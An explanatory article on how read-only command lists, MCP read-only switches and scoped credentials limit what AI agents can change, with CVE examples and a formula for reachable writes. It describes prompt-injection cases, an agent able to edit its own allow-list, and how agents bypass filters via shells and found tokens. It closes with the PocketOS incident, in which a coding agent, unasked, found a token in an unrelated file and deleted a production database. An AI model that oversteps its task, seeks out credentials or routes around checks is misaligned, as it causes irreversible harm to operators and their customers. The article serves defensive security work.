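# Read-only commands and read-only credentials for AI agents: what each one guarantees

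## What stands between an AI agent and a change to a live system?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts when the user states a task in ordinary language. The model issues a tool call, a program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model issues the next call. The tools may give the model access to a web browser, a file system, a company's database or the controls of its cloud account.

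Much of the work people give agents requires only reading, such as finding out why a server is slow or summarising a week of bug reports. An operator who wants the agent to leave the system unchanged can offer it only commands that read, or give it a credential that the service will not accept for writes. A credential, or token, is the secret or signed pass that a service uses to identify the caller and determine what the caller may do. A write is any request that creates, alters or deletes something. People call both arrangements "read-only access", but the command set blocks writes in the first and the service blocks them in the second. This difference matters if the agent tries to reach the system another way.

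### The route of one request

Suppose an agent is asked to cut a cloud bill, and its model outputs a call to delete a database that looks unused. That call is only text that gives the name of a tool and some arguments in a format a program can parse, so it doesn't delete anything by itself.

The harness is the program that runs the model and offers it tools. It reads the tool calls the model writes, and can run a call, refuse it or wait for a person's approval. The harness also sets the agent's command surface, which is the set of commands or tools the agent can call.

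An approved call often goes to a shell, a program that starts other programs from typed commands. The shell starts the cloud provider's command-line program, which takes a typed verb and options. Another common route is through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application (here, the harness) that runs one or more clients, which exchange self-contained requests with servers. Cockroach Labs publishes one such server for its database, CockroachDB. By default, the user's AI tool launches the server as a local subprocess. The server turns the agent's tool calls into SQL database queries and logs in with the user's own database credentials.

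The command-line program and the MCP server both send requests to the service's API (application programming interface), through which the service accepts requests from other programs. The request to delete the database is a short message containing the operation, the database's name and a token. Any other program with the token and a network connection can send the same message. A request sent directly to the API, without the restricted command or tool, is a raw API call.

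The service that receives an agent's request checks the token sent with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. The simplest token, a static API key, works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from another program that has copied the key. Other tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as reading issues in one repository. Cloud providers use identity and access management (IAM) systems to decide which caller may do what. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, for instance, an agent runs under an IAM role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. According to the paper, IAM evaluates the action and the resource on every call.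 If the role lacks permission to delete databases, a call to delete one fails and the agent gets an error message.

### Where a refusal can happen

An enforcement point is a place where a program checks a request and can refuse it. The route above has three: the agent's side, an intermediary such as a remote MCP server or a network gateway, and the service. Surapani and colleagues divide the route into six placements, four of them on the agent's side: a guard next to the model, a guard in the program that coordinates the agent's steps, a wrapper around each tool, and a sandbox that limits files, processes and network access.

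There are two kinds of read-only access. With *application-layer write protection*, the harness, command-line program or tool server blocks writes, but the credential behind it may still permit them. With *credential-layer scoping*, the service itself rejects writes made with the agent's credential. An operator can tell them apart by sending a harmless test write as a raw API call with the agent's own token. If the service carries it out, the protection was in the application layer.

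An intermediary restricts an agent only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent can usually bypass a local MCP server that runs under the same user account as the agent's shell, because the shell can read the files where the server's credentials are stored. Some designs therefore move the credentials into a separate trusted process, called a credential broker.

The service's check is the hardest to avoid, but it uses the least information. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a prompt injection, which is text written to redirect the actions of an agent that reads it. The injected sentence asks for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. A guard next to the model can block the outgoing email, but not if a helper agent calls the email tool by another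 route. A gateway at the email service can check only that the token is valid and the recipient is outside, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. They conclude that only a check on the service's side can guarantee the refusal of a call that bypassed the coordinating program.

Missing context is less of a problem when the rule is "no writes at all", because a service can apply that rule without knowing anything about the user's task. It becomes a problem again once the agent needs some writes and not others.

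### Older principles behind the distinction

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which bear directly on read-only agents. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent that only needs to read bug reports should therefore hold a token that permits nothing else. *Complete mediation* means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The checks must also cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they require a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

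Agents often run without least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them, and they find a violation of least privilege in six of the eleven real attacks they analyse. One reason is that nobody knows in advance what access an agent will need. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list its permissions once, but an agent's needs change with each instruction. For example, an agent needs write access to one text box to comment on an issue, but no write access to summarise it.

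*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, gives a stricter test for the component that does the checking. It describes a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always be invoked, and be small enough for someone to assure that its analysis and tests are complete.

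A harness with a list of permitted commands can fail each of them:

- *Tamper-proof.* Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph. The agent could edit its own settings file, which held the list of commands that ran automatically, so a prompt injection could lengthen the list. The remedy is to put such files out of the agent's reach and require a person's approval for changes.
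- *Always invoked.* A check inside one database tool never runs when the agent reaches the database through a shell. Christodorescu and colleagues warn more generally that enforcement at the tool-call layer can leave gaps, because agent systems lack the stable layers that an operating system puts between a program and the hardware.
- *Checkable.* Anderson rejected the operating system GCOS III as a reference monitor on grounds of size, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A language model that judges each action is far harder to analyse. Christodorescu and colleagues put it this way: a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves an attacker the other 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce the policy.

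The 1972 report also describes a close precursor of the read-only command list. Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the insecure machines of the time, provided that its builders were trustworthy, every reference to the database was checked, and users had only the query facilities, with no means of general programming. An agent can meet the last condition if its only tool is a fixed set of queries, but not if it has a shell, which allows general programming.

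The last of the older ideas concerns borrowed authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It had authority from both the user and its own permission, but no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

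An MCP server with an administrator's token is in the same position as the compiler, and so is the agent itself. Surapani and colleagues show this with an assistant that a user has asked to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and the assistant passes the job to a finance helper without passing on the read-only limit. The payment tool then executes the write with a valid credential.

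### A rule for what the agent can change

These ideas fit into one formula. Let a path *p* be any way for the agent to get a request to the service, such as a database tool, a shell or a script that the agent writes itself. Let F(p) be the set of changes that the filters on that path let through, and let A(c) be the set of changes that the service permits to credential *c*. The changes W that the agent can make are then

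**W = ⋃ F(p) ∩ A(c), over every path p and every credential c usable on p.**

For example, suppose an agent has a read-only database tool and a shell with network access, and the operator is choosing between an administrator's token and a reader's token. The shell does not filter commands, and both tokens work through either the tool or the shell.

| Path | Token | F(p) | A(c) | Possible changes |
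|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tool | Administrator | none | all | none |
| Shell | Administrator | all | all | all |
| Read-only tool | Reader | none | none | none |
| Shell | Reader | all | none | none |

With the administrator's token in place, W is the union of the first two rows, which is everything. The agent can still delete the database even though the read-only tool works correctly. With only the reader's token in place, W is empty with or without the filters. If the administrator's token remains in a configuration file that the shell can read, W includes the second row again.

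So *c* has to range over every credential the agent can obtain, which may be more than the one it received. Saltzer and Schroeder make the same point about people, noting that to learn whether a user could ever access a file, one must check whether the user has access now, whether the user can change the file's access list, whether the user can change who may change that list, and so on. For an agent, a token that can issue other tokens counts as all the tokens it can issue. The sets also have to contain effects rather than command names. If a request labelled "get" alters a record, that alteration belongs in F(p).

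The effective permission along any one path is the intersection of the layers on that path. Guides to connecting agents with databases often state this rule without limiting it to one path. If the harness allows the set of changes H and the MCP server allows the set S, a request through both can make only the changes in H ∩ S ∩ A(c). Adding a layer can shrink this set but not enlarge it, and it does not affect other paths. For example, Cockroach Labs's managed MCP server does not support the SQL command that deletes a database, even when the user has consented to writes, but someone with a sufficiently privileged database login can still send that command from an ordinary database program.

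The intersection describes the whole system only under complete mediation, when every path runs through the same check. The service's own check meets this condition for the objects the service controls, because every request to change them eventually reaches it. W therefore always lies inside the union of the sets A(c), so if no credential the agent can obtain permits a write, W is empty whatever the filters do. W also lies inside the union of the sets F(p), so perfect filters on every path would work just as well, but the operator would have to find every path, including programs the agent has not yet written. Finding every credential is usually easier, though a developer's laptop full of old logins can make that hard too.

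### Mistakes, overreach and attack

How much of W matters in practice depends on why the agent would make a harmful change. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed four causes in a March 2026 engineering post. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent understands the task but goes beyond it. In the summary by gu-log (2026), it finds a credential and uses it, or deletes something that seemed to be in the way. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text redirects the agent. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice. For the choice between restrictions, these four causes reduce to three sources of harm, because overeager and misaligned agents both overstep the task without an outsider's help and can be grouped together.

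Restricting the commands available to an agent protects well against honest mistakes. An agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy and tries to delete it will normally use the deletion command it was given. If it has no such command, the attempt ends in an error message, and the agent has no reason to look for a workaround. This protection is valuable because such mistakes do happen. Anthropic tuned its action-blocking classifier to honest mistakes and overeager behaviour because it had specific examples of them from internal testing.

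An overstepping agent is harder to contain because it may treat the error as another obstacle to finishing the job. Once it searches the disk for a different token, it is trying new combinations of path and credential, which the filter on the original tool doesn't cover.

A compromised agent chooses its actions under an attacker's influence, so it is prudent to assume that it will try every pair in W. Anderson complained in 1972 that the controls on commercial computers were meant to contain accidents and errors, because their designers had never considered deliberate attack. Saltzer and Schroeder excluded mistake-prevention features from their definition of protection. By that definition, a read-only command list in front of a token that can write is mistake prevention rather than protection whenever the agent has a second path to the service.

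## What does a read-only command list guarantee?

A read-only command list filters one path to the service and has no effect on the others. Operators build these filters in three ways. Removing a tool from the agent filters by the tool's name, matching the text of each command against rules filters by its wording, and turning on a read-only setting in the MCP server that carries out the calls filters by the operation each call will perform.

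### Removing a tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads deny rules from a settings file. A rule that contains only a tool's name, such as `Bash` (the tool that runs shell commands), removes that tool from what the model receives, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the model cannot call it. A rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool available but blocks matching calls. Claude Code enforces both kinds of rule itself, whereas an instruction in the prompt not to delete anything only influences what the model tries.

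Removing a tool avoids the need to judge individual calls. But the operator wants to prevent an effect, and a rule that names one tool doesn't block other tools that may have the same effect. Denying Claude Code's web-fetching tool, for example, does not cut the agent off from the web if it still has a shell, because ordinary shell programs can download pages too. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in Cowork, part of its desktop application, where the model runs shell commands through a tool with another name. A deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool also covers Cowork's tool, but an allow rule for `Bash` does not, so Anthropic chose the more restrictive behavior in both cases.

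The harness also needs a way to identify which tools from outside software can write. MCP servers can label their own tools. The label `readOnlyHint` is false by default and `destructiveHint` is true, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that can make destructive changes. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) defines these labels as hints, which a client must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a server's developer wrongly labels a tool read-only, a harness that allows only tools with that label will still allow it.

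### Hiding a tool and refusing its calls

An MCP client sends one request to list a server's tools and another to call a tool by name. A server that applies its read-only setting only to the list hides a deletion tool from the model but still runs it if the client calls it.

The server mcp-server-kubernetes had this flaw. It lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and it offered three settings for restricting the available tools, including one for read-only use. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-46519 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the server applied the settings when it listed tools but not when it received calls, so any client that knew a tool's name could use it in any mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes the restrictions as "effectively cosmetic". Version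 3.6.0 fixed the problem.

Hiding the deletion tool prevents most accidental deletions, because a model normally picks from the tools it is shown. It doesn't stop an attacker, because the tool's name appears in the server's public code and a prompt injection can include it. The name may also be in a model's training data. The server therefore has to check the call itself. Hiding the tool as well is still worthwhile, because it keeps the agent from wasting attempts on calls that will fail.

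### Matching the text of a command

An agent is much less useful for investigation without a shell, so many operators keep the shell and filter the commands. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, an ask rule asks a person for approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. A deny rule for every command that begins with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command.

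An allow rule lets a command run without a permission prompt, but it doesn't block other commands. The permission mode determines what happens to a command that matches no rule. In manual mode, the harness asks a person unless the command is on its built-in list of reads. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also lists a `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any tool the user has not approved in advance, and a `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the prompts. The same allow rules therefore form a strict read-only list in `dontAsk` mode but restrict nothing in `bypassPermissions` mode.

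Before comparing a command with the rules, the harness splits compound commands into their parts. The whole command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, while a deny rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside a loop. The harness also strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. It does not strip development tools such as `npx` and `docker exec`, which also run whatever command follows them, so an allow rule for one of these tools allows almost any command. If the harness cannot parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it prompts the user.

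Claude Code's built-in list includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and the read-only forms of `git`. The exceptions that Anthropic has had to add show how hard it is to call a command a read:

- `find` searches for files, but with certain options it deletes them.
- `ps` lists running programs, but one option makes it print their environment variables, where developers often keep secrets.
- `git` can run scripts that it finds in a directory, so the harness asks before the agent moves to a different directory and runs `git` there.
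- On Windows, merely looking up a file on a network path can send the user's Windows credentials to the other machine.

Part of the `ps` check only arrived in version 2.1.290, so Anthropic is still correcting the list.

Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is an allow rule meant to let `curl`, a program for sending web requests, contact only GitHub. The pattern fails to match a valid request to GitHub if an option comes before the address, or if the address uses HTTPS or is stored in a shell variable.

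If an allow rule misses a harmless command, someone sees an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule misses a harmful one, the command may run. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For restrictions that must hold, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits a command's access to files and the network however the command is written.

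### Qovery's policy for its command-line program

Qovery, whose platform deploys and runs software on its customers' cloud infrastructure, has published a full policy of this type in *Securing AI Agent Access*. The policy is a Claude Code settings file with 90 rules, which a team can adapt and commit to its own repository.

| Tier | Rules | Qovery's criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 42 | Reads that are safe without confirmation | `status`, `log`, the `list` commands |
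| Ask | 9 | Reads that could expose sensitive data, and commands that may write depending on their options | `api`, `shell`, `curl` |
| Deny | 39 | Writes, and commands that print credentials | `deploy`, `delete`, `update`, `token` |

The tiers address both changes and leaks. Even an operator who cares only about changes has reason to deny commands that print a token, because an agent that reads the token can use it to send requests that no command rule covers.

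The most instructive entry is `qovery api`, which sends any request the caller chooses to Qovery's API. Every web request has a method. GET normally reads data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally write it. The command uses GET by default but switches to POST when the caller attaches data with `--field` or `--input`, even if the word POST isn't in the command. The caller can also name a method explicitly. A rule that allowed only reads would therefore have to allow `qovery api` commands except those with one of these options, but Claude Code's command patterns support only wildcards, not exceptions.

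Deny rules can supply part of the missing exception, and Qovery denies the explicit write methods. An operator could also deny `--field` and `--input`, then allow the rest. But this is safe only if the deny list contains every spelling of every option that can turn the request into a write, which is the weakness Anthropic describes. Qovery instead has the harness ask a person about every `qovery api` call and keeps its deny rules as a backstop. Claude Code also lets an operator run a custom script before each call. The script could parse the options properly and pass only GET requests, though its author would still need to know every option. Some GET requests would still be a problem, since Qovery lists five API addresses that return credentials in response to one.

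The policy can also become outdated when a new version of the program adds a command. If the command's verb is `delete`, an existing deny pattern probably blocks it. If the verb is new, say `restart`, no deny rule matches and the permission mode determines what happens. It is worse if the new command starts with a prefix that the policy already allows. The rule for `qovery log` allows anything that follows those two words, so a hypothetical `qovery log purge` would run without a prompt. Qovery advises customers to review the deny list when the program updates, and the same reasoning applies to the allow list.

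A careful policy can still fail because of details in the pattern language. Anthropic documents that a wildcard at the end of a pattern also matches a command with nothing after that point, but only if the pattern has no other wildcard. Many of Qovery's deny patterns also have a wildcard in the middle. Under a literal reading of the rule, these patterns miss a forbidden command that ends at its verb. In manual mode, a person would then be asked to approve a command that the policy was supposed to block. Adding a second rule without the final wildcard fixes this.

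### A read-only switch inside an MCP server

An MCP server can often enforce read-only access better than a command pattern can, because it can check which operation it is about to perform. Qovery's own MCP server is read-only unless the user asks for write mode, and Qovery recommends it over the command list, which the customer has to maintain.

The AWS API MCP Server has such a switch. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and the server validates and runs commands written for AWS's command-line program. A setting called `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY`, off by default, restricts it to reads. AWS describes the restriction in two ways. According to the table of settings, the server allows only operations whose access level in AWS's reference tables "is not Write". According to the notes on credentials, it runs a command only if the command is on a list of known read-only actions. These two rules give different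 results for any operation that AWS labels as neither a read nor a write.

Such operations exist. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five levels:

- *List* shows which resources exist.
- *Read* shows their contents and attributes.
- *Tagging* changes only the tags attached to a resource.
- *Write* creates, deletes or modifies resources.
- *Permissions management* changes who has access.

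`PutBucketPolicy`, which sets the access policy on a storage bucket, is at the permissions management level. Under a literal "not Write" rule, an agent in read-only mode could therefore open a private bucket to outsiders. Tagging can also change who has access, because AWS lets administrators write policies that depend on a resource's tags.

Newer AWS reference material narrows the gap without quite closing it. In its current table for IAM, AWS gives many operations two labels. `AttachRolePolicy` has "Permissions management, Write" and `TagRole` has "Tagging, Write". The machine-readable version of this information has separate true-or-false properties for writing, tagging and managing permissions, and AWS notes that more than one can be true for the same action. Whether an operation counts as "not Write" then depends on how the program reads the label:

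| Label on the operation | Rule: label is not exactly "Write" | Rule: label does not include "Write" | Rule: label is Read or List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | runs | runs | runs |
| Write | refused | refused | refused |
| Tagging | runs | runs | refused |
| Permissions management | runs | runs | refused |
| Permissions management, Write | runs | refused | refused |

Only the last column matches what most people mean by read-only, and it fits AWS's description of a list of known reads. An operator who relies on the setting can check the installed version by having it try to change a tag on a disposable resource. Even the strictest rule relies on AWS's labels, which reflect AWS's judgement about each operation and don't prove that it has no effects. For example, AWS classes `GenerateCredentialReport` as a read, although the call has the harmless effect of making AWS produce a new report.

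The switch also doesn't cover the user's own computer. A command that downloads a file from cloud storage counts as a read in AWS, but it can overwrite a local file without confirmation. By default, the server restricts file paths in commands to a working directory, but it doesn't check references to other files inside those files. A stricter setting rejects all local file paths in commands.

AWS states repeatedly that IAM permissions remain the primary control and that the switch is an extra layer. A July 2026 flaw illustrated the difference. It involved the same server's optional policy file, in which users can list commands to block. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) explains that the server loads the data for enforcing that policy when it starts. If the loading failed, the server ran without the check until somebody restarted it, but IAM still refused whatever the credentials did not permit.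 Version 1.3.47 fixed the flaw. The general remedy is to *fail closed*, which means refusing calls whenever the check is unavailable.

AWS has since replaced this server with a managed one that it hosts. AWS says the replacement has IAM-based permissions and a complete audit log of its calls. The older package is still available, and AWS published version 1.5.0 in August 2026 with a notice that users should migrate.

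### Databases are harder

A database server often has a single tool that accepts any SQL query. A query can read, write, change settings and, in some databases, start other programs, so a read-only check has to cover the whole language. Anthropic once published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, that put each query inside a read-only wrapper. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported that the wrapper failed to stop statements that write. The remedy is to connect as a database user with restricted privileges, and to either replace the server or use the patched version from the software company Zed Industries.

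A researcher first reported that flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the code and archived the project in May 2025, but the published package remained unpatched. In August, people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week, many of them presumably because it was read-only.

Other code has failed in similar ways. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* describes a different database server that did not properly enforce its read-only mode. In August and September 2026, AWS disclosed flaws in three of its own open-source servers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) describes a server whose check missed some operations that write to DocumentDB, Amazon's document database. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) describes a MySQL server whose check misread certain statements. The most serious flaw was in a PostgreSQL server. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026),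 malicious content could cause operating system commands to run on the database's host machine, even in read-only mode, if the server's database role had very high privileges.

AWS fixed all three and each time advised limiting the database account. In the MySQL bulletin, it calls read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the MySQL user's permissions are the effective boundary. For PostgreSQL, it recommends a dedicated role that can only connect and select from the necessary parts of the database, with read-only transactions forced at the role level.

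These disclosures can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because researchers rarely publish reports on servers they find secure. But the disclosures do show that separate teams keep making the same kind of mistake, and that at least one vendor doesn't want customers to rely on its read-only mode.

### The guarantee and its conditions

A read-only command list guarantees that an agent cannot change a service, even with a token that permits writes, if three conditions hold:

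- **No other path.** Every request that the agent can cause to reach the service goes through the list.
- **Correct classification.** Every command that the list lets through leaves the service unchanged, with any arguments the list permits and in the version of the program that is actually installed.
- **Rules the agent cannot edit.** The agent can alter neither the list, nor the permission mode, nor the program that applies them.

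These conditions keep F(p) empty on every path while the agent works. If any of them fails, W can grow to include everything the token permits. A check that turns off after an error also breaks the guarantee, because it leaves the path unfiltered.

If an agent's shell can read the token, the agent can make raw API calls from it, which usually break the path condition. The condition is easier to meet when the agent's only tools are a fixed set on a remote server.

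The editing condition depends on details that few users will have read. Claude Code normally protects `.claude`, the directory that holds a project's rules, but `bypassPermissions` mode also skips the prompts for writes to that directory. An organisation can avoid this problem with managed settings, which users and projects cannot override, and can have Claude Code take permission rules only from those settings. Individual developers have less protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, a *mod*, an add-on that can answer permission checks, may approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login. When a project's rules arrive with somebody else's code, Claude Code applies the allow rules only after the user has trusted the folder, but applies the deny and ask rules at once because they can only restrict.

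### Why use one anyway?

The conditions matter less for honest mistakes, since a mistaken agent has no reason to look for a way round a refusal. It will also probably write the command in its usual form, which Anthropic says a deny rule covers. Under Qovery's policy, an agent that tried to stop production by mistake would normally be refused. Some mistakes will still get through, for instance when the command is inside a script that the agent runs for another purpose. But a settings file takes very little effort to set up, and adding it to the repository shares it with the whole team.

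An allow list also reduces the number of commands a person has to approve. Qovery gives "decision fatigue" as a reason for its policy, since a person who has to approve every generated command gets tired and can misread one that changes production or leaks data. Suppose an agent needs thirty commands to find out why a deployment failed, and twenty-seven of them fetch logs, statuses and lists. If every command needs approval, the person gets thirty prompts and may well stop reading after ten. An allow list leaves only the three that could matter. This works only if the commands are classified correctly, because a write command allowed by mistake runs without review.

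A harness or MCP server that uses a command list can also hold a call until a person decides whether to allow it. An ordinary token can't provide this, because the service accepts or refuses each request according to the token's permissions. With `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT` enabled, the AWS API MCP Server prompts the user before any operation that is not read-only, provided the client program supports such prompts. This is useful for an agent that occasionally needs to write.

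Neither company presents its list as a substitute for a restricted credential. Qovery says its rules apply on top of the token's permissions, and that a read-only token is the strongest safeguard whatever the list contains. It also offers a token whose policy Qovery's service checks on every request.

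## What can a compromised agent do if its token can still write?

A compromised agent can make any change its token allows if it can reach the service without going through the read-only commands. Operators often put a read-only list in front of a token that can write because the service offers nothing narrower. For example, access tokens for Lunch Money, a budgeting app, always permit both reading and writing. Prilik raised this with the app's makers in *Scoped Permissions / Read-Only Access Tokens*, and built an MCP server that filters out writes to connect AI agents more safely.

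### Four conditions for a raw API call

A raw API call can change something only if all four conditions below hold, so an operator can prevent such changes by reliably removing any one of them.

| Condition | Control that removes it | What can defeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or a process it starts, can use a token that permits writes | A read-only token, with every other token out of the agent's reach | An old login in a file or an environment variable |
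| The agent can run programs of its choice, or has a command that sends any API request | A fixed set of tools and no shell | A tool that runs code the agent can edit |
| The network lets the request reach the service | A network rule that blocks the service's address | A build server with its own route to the service |
| The service accepts the token from any client | A token that works only with one client's private key | A private key that the agent can read or use |

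### How an agent comes by a token

Many programs read their tokens from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. By default, a program passes a copy of its variables to every program it starts. If a developer sets a token in a terminal window and then launches a coding agent there, the harness, the shell it opens and every command in that shell receive the token, even if the developer set it hours earlier for another purpose.

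Launching the agent from a clean window removes the inherited copy of the token but leaves other copies on the machine. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. With all three, a program running under the user's account could see the variables held by that user's other programs, including API keys. So if the developer is running a web server with a production token in another window, the agent's shell may be able to obtain that token.

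The cause lies mostly outside the harness. Operating systems protect users from one another, but they normally give all of one user's programs much the same access, including to files. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, has a command-line program that, like many others, saves a login session on the user's machine. File permissions can stop other users from reading that saved login, but they don't stop an agent that runs as the file's owner.

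The remedy is to run the agent under a separate user account, or in a container or virtual machine, with no token except the one for the task. A credential broker keeps even that token from the agent.

### Execution and the network

The second condition holds for most coding agents. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand et al., 2026) defines six levels of autonomy for such systems, from L0, where the system completes lines of code, to L5, where it starts tasks on its own. From L3 upwards, the agent runs commands, tests and package installers. Even without a shell, an agent that can edit test files and start the tests can run almost any program, because the test runner executes whatever those files contain. A general API command such as Qovery's gives the agent the same reach without any programming.

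A network rule can still stop the request, most easily if the agent's read-only tool runs on a different machine from the agent. The operator can then block the agent's access to the service's address and leave it open for the tool. If both run on one laptop, a simple address rule can't block the agent's direct calls to the service without also blocking the tool, because both need the same address.

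A filter that inspects each request could separate reads from writes, but checking the HTTP method isn't always enough. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which the request body specifies what the caller wants. Railway's *Public API* gives a single address for all requests, and its examples use POST even to fetch the user's name. A gateway that refused POST to stop deletions would therefore block harmless reads too. Instead, it has to decrypt the request and check whether the body contains a *query*, GraphQL's term for a read, or a *mutation*, its term for a write.

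The request may also come from a different machine. Jha and colleagues describe highly autonomous agents that edit the pipelines used to build and deploy software. A pipeline often runs on a server with its own token and network access, so an agent that can change the pipeline's instructions can make the server send the request. An operator can guard against this by requiring a person to approve changes to the pipeline before they run, and by giving the pipeline a token with only the permissions it needs.

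### Bearer tokens and client-bound tokens

Railway has scripts send its API tokens as *bearer tokens*, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. The service therefore treats a request from the agent's own script the same as one from the read-only tool. Some services also apply rules based on how a request reached them, as AWS does for calls through its managed MCP server.

A client-bound token works only together with a private key that one client holds. One way to build this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension of OAuth, which is a standard that lets a user authorise a program without sharing a password. It works like this:

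1. The client creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which checks them.
2. The authorization server issues a token tied to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For each request, the client signs a short statement that includes the request's method, its address and the time. It sends this statement along with the token.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the key's fingerprint with the token's. It refuses the request if they don't match, or if the statement is too old or belongs to a different request.

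Mutual TLS has a similar effect, but there the client proves that it holds the key when it opens the encrypted connection.

With either method, a copy of the token is useless without the key. But a signature only proves that the sender could use the key, which an agent may be able to do. If the key is in a file that the agent can read, the agent can copy it along with the token. A security chip that never releases the key prevents this copying, but if the chip serves every program that the user runs, the agent may still be able to request a signature.

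Binding a token to a key therefore mainly prevents someone from using a stolen token on another machine. To stop an agent on the same machine, the operator must also keep the key from the agent, for example by running the read-only tool under a separate user account. The token then works only through the tool, which checks every request against its command list.

### An example with numbers

To illustrate the rule W = ⋃ F(p) ∩ A(c) with invented numbers, suppose a token permits 20 writes and 40 reads, and the operator's command list exposes 25 of the reads.

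Without a shell, the agent can act only through the command list. The list allows no writes, so F(p) is empty. The token permits 20 writes, but the intersection of those writes with F(p) is still empty, so the agent can change nothing.

A shell that meets the other conditions gives the agent a second path. F(p) for that path contains every change, so its intersection with A(c) is all 20 writes. The agent can also make the 15 reads the operator left off the list, perhaps because they return secrets.

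If the operator replaces the token with one that permits only the 40 reads, A(c) is empty and the agent cannot write on either path. It can still perform all 40 reads through the shell.

| Paths | Token | Reads available | Writes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command list | 60 operations | 25 | 0 |
| Command list and shell | 60 operations | 40 | 20 |
| Command list | 40 reads | 25 | 0 |
| Command list and shell | 40 reads | 40 | 0 |

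If the operator mistakenly included a command that writes among the 25 listed, an agent without a shell can make that one kind of change. With a shell, it can make all 20 kinds, as before. With the read-only token, it can make none, provided the service correctly classifies the operation as a write.

If one of the writes creates new tokens, 20 is only a lower bound. It is also a poor measure of harm, because 19 of the writes might rename things while the other deletes the database.

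### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent met all four conditions at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to Friday 24 April. The company's founder published a long account on X the next day.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which stores a service's data.

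The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line program. The agent sent Railway's API a single request with the token and the volume's identifier, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

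The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

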